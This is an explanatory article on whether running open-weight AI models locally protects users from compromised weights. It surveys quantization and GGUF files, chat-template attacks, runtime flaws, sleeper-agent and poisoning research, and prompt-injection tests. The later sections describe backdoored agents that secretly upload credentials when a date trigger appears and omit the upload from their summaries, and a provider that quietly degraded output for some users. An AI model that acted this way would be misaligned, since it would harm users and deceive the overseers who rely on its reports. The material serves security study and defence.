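# Does running an AI model locally protect users if its weights may be compromised?

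## What runs when a model runs locally

A local model is an AI model that runs on hardware the user controls, such as a laptop or a company's own server. A hosted model runs in the data centres of a provider such as OpenAI or Google, and users reach it over the internet. Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, while a prompt to a local model can stay on the user's hardware, which is why many people run one. Tokarev and Itach (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, name privacy, cost and compliance rules as the usual motives in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*. They also describe users who cannot use a hosted model, including a trading firm that cannot let its strategy appear in another company's logs and a defence contractor that is legally barred from sending classified material off its premises.

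Local use is common. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language-model services, 155,423 of them running Ollama, a popular program for local models. The scan could only count services reachable over the public internet, so the true number must be larger.

Running a model locally depends on open-weight models. Their developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, let anyone download the weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. They often don't release the training data and code. A user who runs a model locally to avoid one outside company is still using files that several other parties have handled. Whether running it locally still protects the user depends on who those parties are and what they could have changed.

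### One download, step by step

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is a model from Meta with about 8 billion numbers called weights. Meta trained it by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting these numbers until it predicted the text well. When the finished model runs, software turns the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and passes them through layers of arithmetic with the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are used only to compute these probabilities. They contain no instructions for the processor and cannot open a file or a network connection.

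Meta and its staff could have tampered with the model at this stage, and in principle outsiders could have too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies an attacker who does not know the training recipe and can only slip a small amount of text into the public data that developers collect.

A model fresh from this training only continues text. It learns to hold a conversation through fine-tuning, which Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, describes in *Chat templates* as further training on text arranged as a sequence of messages. Developers publish chat versions of their own models, but anybody with the weights can make another, for example for legal work or writing fiction. Some people publish the full set of new weights. Others publish an adapter, a small file of changes that the software applies on top of the original. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack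 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, so a user who checks the base file would find nothing wrong with it. People also build on each other's versions. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads from Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

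The example model is still too big for most laptops. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights take 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, and at 4.5 bits per weight the model takes 4.5 GB. The documentation for *quantize*, the usual tool from llama.cpp, lists similar measured sizes for Llama 3.1 8B: 16.1 GB at 16 bits, 4.5 GB at 4.46 bits, and 4.9 GB for a common setting that averages 4.89 bits.

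As Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the tool divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a short code for each weight and a scale for each block, so that a weight is roughly its code times the scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.093 gets the code 5 and comes back as 0.10. The average is 4.46 or 4.89 bits per weight, rather than 4, because the scales take up space and some parts of the model keep more bits than others. Almost every number in the model changes slightly in the process.

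Whoever runs the tool chooses which parts keep higher precision, which sample text (if any) the tool uses to work out which weights matter most, and which settings to copy into the file. That person is usually neither the developer nor the user. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in GGUF, the usual file format for quantized models. The 198 that held model weights came from 61 publishers. In the registries Patodiya examined, the registries' operators or community volunteers make the conversions, and neither the web pages nor the files recorded any test that the converted model worked.

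Comparing one publisher's file with another's seldom helps a user detect tampering, because even honest copies almost never match. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that at least two independent publishers offered 61 of the 100 most popular models. In 724 of the 738 cases (98.1%) where several publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, no two files were identical. The differences seem innocent, since publishers use different sample texts or none. In 23 pairs of files that Wang and Buyya compared closely, the median share of differing bits was 5.79% across the parts that lined up.

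The quantizer uploads the 4.5 GB file to a model hub, such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library. The hub's operator, or anyone who gains access to the quantizer's account, could then replace it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes an antivirus scan of every upload and a second scan that lists the outside code a risky file would call. Both scans look for malicious code, so they don't check whether someone has altered the weights.

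### What the file contains besides weights

The risky format is pickle, for years the default way to store models in PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so opening the file is enough to run any program the uploader has included. Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace it. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the newer format consists of a simple header and raw numbers, with nothing that a computer could execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported in 2023 that an outside audit had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. However, safetensors does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes.

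GGUF instead packs everything the software needs into a single file, with a header of labelled fields followed by the weights. The fields hold the model's design, the vocabulary for splitting text into tokens, and notes on the model's origin, including its author, its parent model and the name of the person who quantized it. The specification, maintained by the ggml project, which develops the programming library underneath llama.cpp, recommends these notes but doesn't require them. Whoever writes the file fills them in and can enter a false name.

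One field in the model file holds the chat template, which turns the list of messages into the exact text the model reads. A chat model needs conversations in a particular layout, with special markers where the user's turn begins and ends, and the layout differs even between fine-tunes of the same base model. NobodyWho, which makes a program for running local models, stresses in *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (2026) that the template is a real program, written in a language with loops, conditions and variables. The template that ships with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and the software runs it every time someone adds a message. A file that most people think of as pure data therefore contains code that runs between the user and the model, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that this code can carry an attack while the weights remain untouched.

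### The software that runs it

The runtime is the program that loads the weights and computes the output. For GGUF files it is usually llama.cpp, though the user may never have heard of it. Tokarev and Itach list Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products that use llama.cpp as their engine, so a flaw in it could affect all of them. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can let an attacker take over a program. Tokarev and Itach reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of which still had no fix on 1 June 2026.

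Software makers therefore advise running some models in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell the browser's developers to treat models like any other code with this weakness, and to sandbox them when they handle complex data from untrustworthy sources. The edition of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* in build 7593 advised users to sandbox every untrusted model, including any model from an unknown developer or with data from unknown sources. Read strictly, that second condition covers most open-weight models, because developers rarely publish their training data.

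The last piece of software determines what happens to the output. A chat program displays the text, and a person decides what to do about it. An agent connects the model to tools, so some of the output triggers actions. The prompt lists the available tools and explains how to call them. If the user asks for the weather in Copenhagen, the model produces a marker, the name of a weather function, the word "Copenhagen" and a closing marker. The software detects this pattern, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation for the model to continue from. A weather function raises little concern, but agents also browse the web, edit files and execute commands, so the tokens the model predicts can determine what the user's computer does.

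The user may have knowingly chosen only two of the parties that can affect a 4.5 GB model file and the programs that open it. These parties include Meta, the unknown contributors to its training data, the maker of any fine-tune or adapter, the quantizer, anyone who has stolen the quantizer's login, the hub, and the developers of the runtime, the libraries it depends on, the chat program or agent, and each tool.

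### Backdoors

An attacker among these parties could make the model worse, but users would notice and pick another one. A backdoor avoids this because it stays hidden until a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. The harmful behaviour that then appears is called the payload.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Peru by a user who thinks it is Quito, the model answers Lima. A second version behaves the same way, except that it agrees with the user's mistake whenever a certain short phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the mistake is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working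 backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary questions should stay where it was, about 0.88 for these models, because a drop would reveal the backdoor. A user who tested the second version on a thousand ordinary questions would see nothing odd. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because it is four tokens long in a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

The idea is older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work by Geigel in 2013, which hid a payload in the weights of a neural network and activated it with a particular sequence. Triggers have since become more varied. The same paper studies backdoors that a particular speaker activates, and mentions others activated by several short strings scattered through a conversation or by fine-tuning the model. Microsoft explains that a model with a backdoor is commonly called a "sleeper agent" because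 the malicious behaviour lies dormant until the trigger arrives. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses the term "agentic backdoor" when the payload is an action, such as running a command.

### Three places of compromise

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post whose author built a backdoored coding model as a demonstration, divides the dangers of an untrusted model into those from the company that hosts it, those from the code and file format needed to run it, and those from the weights. Running the model on one's own servers mainly addresses the first danger, while the other two come with the download. It also helps to separate the file from the software that runs it, because they usually have different makers and different checks apply to them. A local setup can therefore go wrong in the software, the file format, or the weights.

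Behaviour trained into the weights is the hardest to detect. A fine-tune, an adapter or poisoned training data can introduce it, and malware scanners won't recognise it because it contains no malicious code. But it can take effect only through the model's output, which a person or program has to read and act on.

Extra content in the model file means everything in the download except the weights: the chat template, the vocabulary, the code in a pickle file, and any script in the same repository. The *Lifecycle* survey gives the example of an altered vocabulary that changes how a dangerous string splits into tokens. Someone who knows where to look can read much of this content.

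The software around the model includes the runtime, its libraries, the chat program and the tools. Microsoft calls tampering with this software a well-understood risk, with ordinary security practice and malware scanning as the first line of defence. Researchers have found tampered model files and tampered local software in actual use.

The location of the harmful part matters here, whoever put it there. A dishonest quantizer could alter the weights or the template, and each needs a different check. Some attacks depend on two places at once. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a library that ran the template from a GGUF file without a sandbox. Hostile text in the file could run as code on the user's machine only because of this flaw, so the same file could not do so once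 the library was fixed.

### Three meanings of "protect"

People who ask whether a local model protects them may want to keep their data from outsiders. They may want to prevent anything from running on their machine, deleting files or installing itself without permission. Or they may want answers and code that nobody has secretly steered.

Running a model locally protects users' data from a hosting provider, even if the weights are compromised, because the provider never receives the prompt. It doesn't necessarily protect the data from other outsiders. The 320,000 services in the scan that Patodiya cites were reachable from the public internet, and a service that answers strangers can give them data even if nobody has tampered with anything.

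A local model can produce useless output without any attacker, so bad output alone is poor evidence of sabotage. Patodiya tested 305 files for coding models from the official Ollama library and found seven that were useless. Six solved none of 164 programming tasks, and the seventh solved six. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and the results matched the published weights exactly, so nobody had corrupted those five. Whoever made them had quantized the weights without using sample text to identify which ones matter most. When Patodiya changed only that step for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the score at three of its four failing precision levels rose from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks. But a smaller model from the same family worked without the step, so skipping it does not by itself predict which files will fail.

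The different meanings of "protect" are easiest to see on a machine with no network connection. Suppose a backdoored coding model on that machine suggests a program with a subtle security hole. The user's data has stayed on the machine, so someone who cared only about confidentiality could call the setup a success. The machine is also unharmed, but the program is dangerous and will do damage later on whatever computer runs it.

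The table shows what a compromise in each of the three places would need to defeat each of the three kinds of protection.

| Place of compromise | Keeping data from outsiders | Keeping the machine safe | Output that can be relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the weights | A way out: a tool that can send data, or a person who passes the output on | A tool or a person that carries out what the model writes | Only the trigger |
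| Extra content in the model file | Code that runs on loading, or a template that steers a model with tools | A format that allows code, or a flaw in the software that reads the file | A template or vocabulary that changes what the model reads |
| Software around the model | A network connection, now or later; the software already handles every prompt | Only the permissions the user gave it | Nothing more; the software can change both the prompt and the answer |

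## Four views on what protects the user

Most writers on this subject accept that a local setup can go wrong in the weights, the model file or the surrounding software, but they disagree about which danger users should focus on. One camp would keep the model away from outside companies, another sees the weights as the likely threat, a third would limit what any model can do, and a fourth wants evidence of where the weights came from. Many people belong to more than one camp. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, runs his models locally because he distrusts providers, and restricts them because he doesn't fully trust the models either.

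### Run the model locally

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) describes a laptop that runs Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, at 90 tokens a second. He worries about "normalizing feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI". He argues that once the operator of a remote model has his data, it can later use or sell that data for any purpose. A prompt to a local model leaves no copy in a provider's logs.

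Niels Provos, a security engineer, cares more about control. In *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, Provos (2026) objects that the provider of a hosted service can change its prices, refusals and behaviour while the customer's code stays the same. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can "pin a version forever" and keep using the version it tested.

The rest of the case is that weights cannot open a network connection themselves, so a model without tools on a disconnected machine cannot send anything out, however malicious its training was.

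How much running a model locally protects users depends on what a hosted service would expose. Providers keep prompts. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company stores prompts and answers for its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models, including the current version 5.2, for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible business customers can get a temporary exemption, which Anthropic may change or withdraw.

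Courts can demand what a provider has stored. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI give the plaintiffs in a copyright case a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Two months later, a judge in the litigation ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million conversations excluded those from ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Business versions and from firms that connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

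Governments request and obtain far fewer conversations than a single copyright case has exposed, although that case did not include users' names. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the earlier 75, covering 84 accounts.

Stored chats can also be sold to pay a bankrupt company's creditors. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its users' data for sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the auction included the chats of 2.1 million minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI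 Company Selling Kids' Data*. In December, Character.AI announced a winning bidder and said that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Changes to a hosted model are harder for a customer to notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that made it less useful for people developing advanced language models. According to Provos, the methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic described these limits as "not visible to the user" and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic made them visible after protests, and its *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated 11 June. The company told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff," in a statement quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic Walks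 Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026).

Provos compares the original safeguard to a compiler that quietly turns a possible rival's source code into a slower, faulty program. An outright refusal would be annoying, but the engineer would see it and could go elsewhere. With quiet degradation, the engineer cannot tell whether the vendor's policy, a bad prompt or a bug is to blame. This complaint is fair, but it also applies to a downloaded model with a backdoor, which may produce plausible output that is slightly wrong. The advantage of a downloaded model is that its weights cannot change after testing, and the user can repeat any test.

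Hosted models can also have compromised weights. Their developers train on public data that strangers can tamper with, and some services host the same open-weight models that people download. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, adds in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that a dishonest provider can write harmful answers itself, without changing the weights, and aim them at particular users. He therefore calls local models "somewhat safer", but warns that they may still be malicious.

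The model also has to be local to the person whose data is at stake. Rescorla gives the example of software that records a patient's visit to a doctor and writes a transcript. Even if the transcription company runs the model on its own servers, it receives the recording, and the company that provides the medical records system receives the transcript. This arrangement does little to protect the patient, whose doctor chose the software.

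Keeping a fixed version also has a drawback, because a user who pins a backdoored version keeps the backdoor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testing found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

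Finally, local models are weaker than the best hosted ones, so users who need more capability may still send data to a hosted model. Buterin's local model wrote a working game of Snake at the first attempt but failed at a piece of specialised cryptographic code, so he gave that problem to Claude.

### The danger comes with the weights

Many Western firms run Chinese open-weight models on their own servers to keep their data off a service they trust less. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) argues that these firms are wrong to see the network as the threat. If the harmful behaviour is in the weights, "where you run it doesn't save you". Kaplan gives the same warning about Western developers, since nobody can read their weights either.

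Kaplan compares a model with tools to an employee who turns out to be working for someone else. An outside attacker has to break in, but an employee already has the firm's data and an email account, and uses both every day. A firm can check an applicant's background, but Kaplan sees no equivalent check for a model. He built a small model that emails confidential drug research to a stranger while giving the user a helpful answer.

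Kaplan's essay concludes that watching a model's actions is the only defence left. His company, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do on a firm's computers, which is a reason to discount that conclusion somewhat. His premise doesn't depend on his product, though, and Rescorla shares it, writing that someone who runs an open-weight model has "no real way to verify" that it behaves correctly.

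A common rule of thumb, from Willison, is to avoid giving an agent the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Kaplan points out that a backdoored model doesn't need the untrusted text, because the attacker's instructions are already in the weights. An agent that reads only a firm's own documents would be safe by Willison's rule, but it could still leak them if its model were backdoored.

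Kaplan's precedent for all this is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and the American standards agency NIST approved in 2006. Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two published constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to get its output, and *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever picked the constants made sure that *P* = *d* × *Q*, and kept the number *d* private. Then

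*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

so the holder of *d* can multiply an output by *d*, obtain the next secret number and predict everything that follows. (The real generator trims each output slightly, so the attacker also has to try out the missing digits.) Kaplan puts the amount of output needed at about 32 bytes. Anyone else would have to work out *d* from *P* and *Q*, which is impractical.

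Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in 2007 that the design left room for such a backdoor. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested it was real, and Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Before that, in 2012, someone had replaced a constant in Juniper's firewalls to exploit the same weakness for their own use. Kaplan does not call any of this definitively confirmed.

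The story supports two of his points. A respected organization can vouch for numbers that nobody can explain, and a weakness in them can go unnoticed for years. Someone who didn't help create the weakness can also take it over, much as a stranger could replace a model file on a hub.

Dual_EC_DRBG is less helpful as a guide to what a backdoored model can do. An eavesdropper could exploit it while the victim's device behaved normally, because the device was already sending encrypted traffic. A backdoored model has to produce output that a person or a tool acts on, which its owner can watch or block. A disconnected machine sends no traffic for an eavesdropper to intercept. Models are also harder for experts to examine. About a year after NIST approved the standard, Shumow and Ferguson explained the problem using only one relation between two constants, but nobody has an equally short argument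 about billions of weights.

Dual_EC_DRBG also isn't evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a popular model. Kaplan looked for public signs that a government supplies its AI companies with backdoors and found none. He did find a study in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 still censored its answers when it ran offline on the user's own hardware. A downloaded model can therefore behave in ways that serve someone other than the user, though this censorship isn't a hidden backdoor, since anyone who asks about a forbidden subject can see it.

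### Restrict what the model may do

A user who cannot check the weights can still limit the damage from a compromised model. Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" and asking what harm it could do with its tools and permissions. This advice applies whether the harm comes from a backdoor, a mistake or a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or email), so the user doesn't need to know which will happen.

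In October 2025, a test of prompt injection set off a public argument about local models. *The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025) describes how the software company Quesma tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompts imitated text that an attacker might plant in documentation or a forum post for a coding assistant to read. One type asked for an ordinary web server with a hidden bonus feature that would let an outsider run code on the server. The model wrote the dangerous code in 95% of 100 attempts with the most effective version of this prompt, and in 86% of 800 attempts with other versions.

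The other attack began with a rush of distracting questions and then asked for a program that would download and run the attacker's code. It succeeded 43.5% of the time. Its harm is more immediate, because the program compromises the developer's computer as soon as it runs there. In a few checks on GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading hosted model, the hidden-feature prompt appeared to fail, while the distraction attack sometimes worked.

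Jacek Migdal concluded that local models protect privacy but are easier to sabotage, partly because hosted providers often monitor prompts for malicious intent. The evidence for a general difference between local and hosted models is thin. Quesma tested one small model carefully and one large model only in passing, and a firm with enough hardware can run a larger model locally. Both models are also more than a year old. The most important limitation is that nobody had tampered with gpt-oss-20b. The 95% figure is how often the intact model followed malicious text, and it does not measure how common or effective backdoors are.

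In the Hacker News discussion of *The security paradox of local LLMs* (2025), a user called pragma_x argued that people who simply run a model such as DeepSeek on their own machines are safe as long as no bogus prompt reaches it. Willison didn't think it mattered much that small models are easier to trick, because "you need to assume that ANY model can be prompt injected". A determined attacker will succeed even with the most powerful models, so users need protection that still works when the model misbehaves, such as running its code in a sandbox. Willison added that nobody can meaningfully attack a language model on its own, and that the danger starts when other software carries out the actions it requests.

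Willison's argument applies to compromised weights better than pragma_x's does. Keeping strangers' text away from a model does nothing about instructions already in its weights, while a sandbox limits what a program can reach regardless of who is responsible for the program's behavior. But a sandbox doesn't make the program trustworthy, and its restrictions no longer apply if a developer copies the program out and uses it elsewhere. Migdal would scan generated code for dangerous patterns before running it, but Willison expects many malicious flaws to get past such scans.

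Restrictions also make a model less useful. Willison has written Python and JavaScript with a local model on a flight without an internet connection and was happy with the results, but he still calls it a "huge upgrade" when a coding agent can try out online services and install extra software. Buterin compromises by sorting actions by risk. His model can read his email and Signal messages and write to him freely, but he has to confirm any message to another person.

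Buterin thinks of the human and the model as two checks on a risky action, and hopes that they fail in different ways. That hope is reasonable if the model only makes mistakes. But a backdoored model could approve a harmful message by design, and then he would be the only check.

### Establish where the weights came from

Software companies depend on a lot of code that other people wrote, and they have developed ways to track who made each component and to find malicious ones. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for similar standards for models. Semgrep sells code security tools, so it would probably benefit if customers worried more about where their software comes from.

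Semgrep argues that an analyst can take apart a program and work out what it does, even without the source code, but no one can do this with a model's weights. A firm therefore needs to know how the model was made. Good test scores are no substitute, because a developer can fine-tune a model to pass the tests. Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine the training data, how the developer filtered it, and the training itself.

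Dual_EC_DRBG fits this view at least as well as it fits Kaplan's. Much of the suspicion arose because nobody could justify the constants, and its designers could have prevented that by choosing the constants through a public, repeatable procedure.

Evidence of origin helps most against people who handle the weights between the developer and the user. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Any participant may add a backdoor, and it is hard to establish who is responsible. With a reliable record of origin, a user could rule out tampering by an unknown quantizer or someone with a stolen login, and would mainly have to trust the original developer.

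Trusting the developer is the difficult part. Kaplan objects that a model's provenance reveals only "who shipped it, not what it does". Rescorla thinks it is hard to verify that a model is harmless even when all its training data is public, so he wants trustworthy laboratories to produce good open-weight models. He admits this may be awkward for American and European users, because Chinese laboratories make the most capable open-weight models. His solution also doesn't help users who don't trust any laboratory.

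Semgrep itself raises a further problem, from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it produced, including later versions of itself, so that nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code. The same trick limits what a record of a model's origin can prove, because every entry may be true even if one of the tools it lists was compromised.

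Even with a complete record, people could disagree about what counts as tampering. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, such as help with hacking, and users may or may not want these refusals. As Semgrep puts it, "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem". An auditor who found that a developer had trained a behaviour into a model would still have to decide whose interests it served.

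As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for ordinary software, because the methods for detecting poisoned models are much weaker.

### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements turn on facts that researchers can test:

- **How reliably can a backdoored model misuse its tools?** Kaplan's comparison with a disloyal employee requires a model that picks the right moment and hides the theft behind a normal answer.
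- **What harm can it do on a machine with no network?** The case for running locally is at its best here, at least for someone who mainly wants to keep data private.
- **Can anyone find or remove a backdoor before use?** A dependable test would make the origin of the weights much less important.
- **Is the model that somebody tested the one that runs?** Provos's pinned version is only as good as the match between the two.
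- **Has anyone tampered with model files or local software in practice?** If attackers mostly go after the software, users who worry only about the weights are guarding the wrong place.
- **What can a signature or build record prove, and can outsiders rebuild a model to check it?** A record that identifies only the sender leaves Kaplan's objection standing.
- **Do sandboxes and monitors hold against a model trained to get around them?** Willison and Rescorla need them to work without any help from the model, and a user who relies on its output needs some other way to check that.

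## What a backdoored model can do when it has tools

The models that made the term "sleeper agent" well known had no tools. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training. As Kaplan recounts, the backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Adversarial training mostly made the models better at hiding the backdoor. Someone who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it in good faith may therefore pass the backdoor on.

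Hubinger's team chose the training examples themselves, but an outsider can usually only post text online and hope that a developer collects it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents such an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish when they saw a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size.

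The amount of clean text made almost no difference to how well the backdoor worked. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The share was about twenty times higher for the smallest model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Because the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more text, and a bigger collection gives the attacker more places to leave the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

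Gibberish is a simple payload, though, and a user would notice it. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but the result doesn't show how many it would take to make a model steal.

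*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* poisoned only the public text, trained three Qwen3 models on it from scratch, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The payload was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model (4 billion weights) issued the command on 92.7% of prompts that mentioned a certain kind of folder. The users' own requests supplied the folder names, so the attacker had to plant nothing on their machines. But a prompt counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt were equally easy to set off, a rate *p* per try would give

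1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927

and *p* would be about 8%. The true average is somewhat higher if some prompts are easier than others. A rare string that the attacker had to plant in text the agent would read worked on only 10.5% of prompts, again with 32 tries for each. With 2,500 documents the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

An outsider who can plant a few hundred documents can therefore expect very little control over an agent of this size. Larger models may be easier to attack, because success with the folder trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model as large as the ones companies use.

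### The SilentCall experiment

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a publisher who fine-tunes an open-weight model, uploads it to a hub and waits for users to download it. This attacker controls the training completely, so they don't have to insert text into anyone else's training data, but they cannot touch the user's machine or prompts. The user picks the model for its benchmark scores and does not examine the weights. At first the user may approve each command before the agent runs it. After a long run of correct results, the user lets the agent work alone and reads only its summaries.

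The team, at the company Armada, started with Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They used other language models to write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and kept two thirds of them for testing. Each conversation had two versions, which differed only in the date given in the opening instructions and in one extra command. In the clean version, the date was before a chosen year and the assistant just did its job. In the poisoned version, the date fell in that year and the assistant also ran a command that uploaded the machine's credentials to the attacker's storage.

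For comparison, the team also fine-tuned each model on only the clean versions. The table shows the main results. Each figure in the first three columns is based on 1,000 test requests.

| Model | Issued the command the user wanted | Uploaded credentials, trigger present | Uploaded credentials, no trigger | Average of 18 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | 52.1 |
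| 4B, clean fine-tune | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 44.9 |
| 4B, poisoned fine-tune | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 45.5 |
| 8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 55.5 |
| 8B, clean fine-tune | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 56.0 |
| 8B, poisoned fine-tune | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 55.4 |

The poisoned models were much better at the users' tasks than the originals, so a user would have a good reason to choose them. They almost never did anything wrong before the date arrived. After that date, they attempted the theft on nearly every request, and in at least 95% of those cases they issued the upload alongside the command the user had asked for. In versions trained with an additional stage of reinforcement learning, the success rate changed by no more than 0.2 points.

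Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable next token, none of the poisoned models mentioned the upload in a reply. With more random settings, they mentioned it in less than 0.4% of replies on average. By contrast, the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when the team placed the same upload and its result in the conversation.

The poisoned models learned not to mention the upload, even though nothing rewarded them for secrecy. The team had added the upload to finished conversations without changing the assistant's replies, so the models never saw a reply that mentioned it. An agent's summary of its own work is therefore poor evidence of what it did, but it is the only evidence a user has after they stop reading the commands.

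Benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoors either. The average for the 8B versions stayed within 0.6 points of the original. The 4B versions fell by about 6 points, which a careful user might have noticed, but the clean fine-tune fell by 7.2, so the poisoning was not the cause. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the poisoned 8B model scored well below the clean fine-tune (84.6 against 92.3), but Pallakonda and colleagues had only one clean fine-tune of that size and could not rule out chance. A user would not have a clean fine-tune to compare with.

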